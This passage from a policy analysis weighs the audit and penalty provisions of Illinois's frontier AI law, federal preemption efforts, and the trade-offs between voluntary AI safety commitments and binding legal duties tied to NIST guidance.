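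The required audit covers compliance, so an auditor can check whether the company published its framework, followed it and reported incidents. That should catch a company that promises a month of red-teaming and does a week, but it may not help if the company promised only a week, because the law leaves such choices to the developer. Illinois also appears to follow California's approach to outside standards, so auditors who want a detailed list of records to request may have to voluntarily use the one in NIST's unfinished draft.

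Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost. The fine alone would therefore give a large company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Bad publicity, or a customer that insists on seeing the results, may matter more.

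Federal officials could still weaken the state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act in November so that it would override only less strict state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes.

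### Voluntary guidance or legal duties

Reed defended the 2023 commitments by arguing that AI was advancing faster than anything the government had dealt with before. The voluntary commitments did come sooner than legal duties. Seven companies accepted them in July 2023, while Commerce didn't propose its reporting rule until September 2024 and never finalized it. The first compulsory audits in Illinois will start almost four and a half years after the companies made their commitments.

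Evaluation methods also change quickly, and NIST can revise a guideline without new legislation. A law passed in late 2024 might have required developers to report scores on Cybench, but evaluators soon needed harder tests. SIIA made a related point about immature methods in its comments on the misuse draft.

Voluntary cooperation can also give testers better access. Developers have given the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and a company may explain a worrying result more openly if it doesn't expect a fine. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. But the company chooses what the testers see, and access that depends on goodwill can end if the relationship deteriorates.

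The case for legal duties is strongest for companies that decline to make voluntary commitments. Those commitments don't bind them, and some of their models may be the most dangerous. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting of AI incidents, liability rules, and government power to stop the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would require companies to give the NSA access to their models before release. Even the Biden White House called its voluntary commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

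Customers and courts can put pressure on some of those companies. Ropes & Gray warns that companies outside the 2026 federal testing framework may face informal pressure to join. It compares this with California's certification of companies that sell AI to the state, which could shape expectations in the wider market. Such pressure works best on companies that sell to governments or large businesses, and would have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download.

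Another argument for legal duties is that they could make companies easier to compare, though a duty to publish does not achieve this by itself. Two companies can both comply with SB 53 while using different tests and thresholds. Wang and colleagues found that vague commitments made even simple scores hard to assign, and an auditor would have the same problem with a vague law. The 2023 order was better designed in this respect because it required reporting and left the testing method to NIST, which could update it.

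But if a law requires companies to follow whatever NIST currently recommends, any weakening of the guidance also weakens the law, as would have happened in 2025, when the guidance lost its recommendation on thresholds. A legislature could avoid this by naming a particular version and reviewing its choice every year or two, but NIST has not yet finished any version of the misuse guideline.
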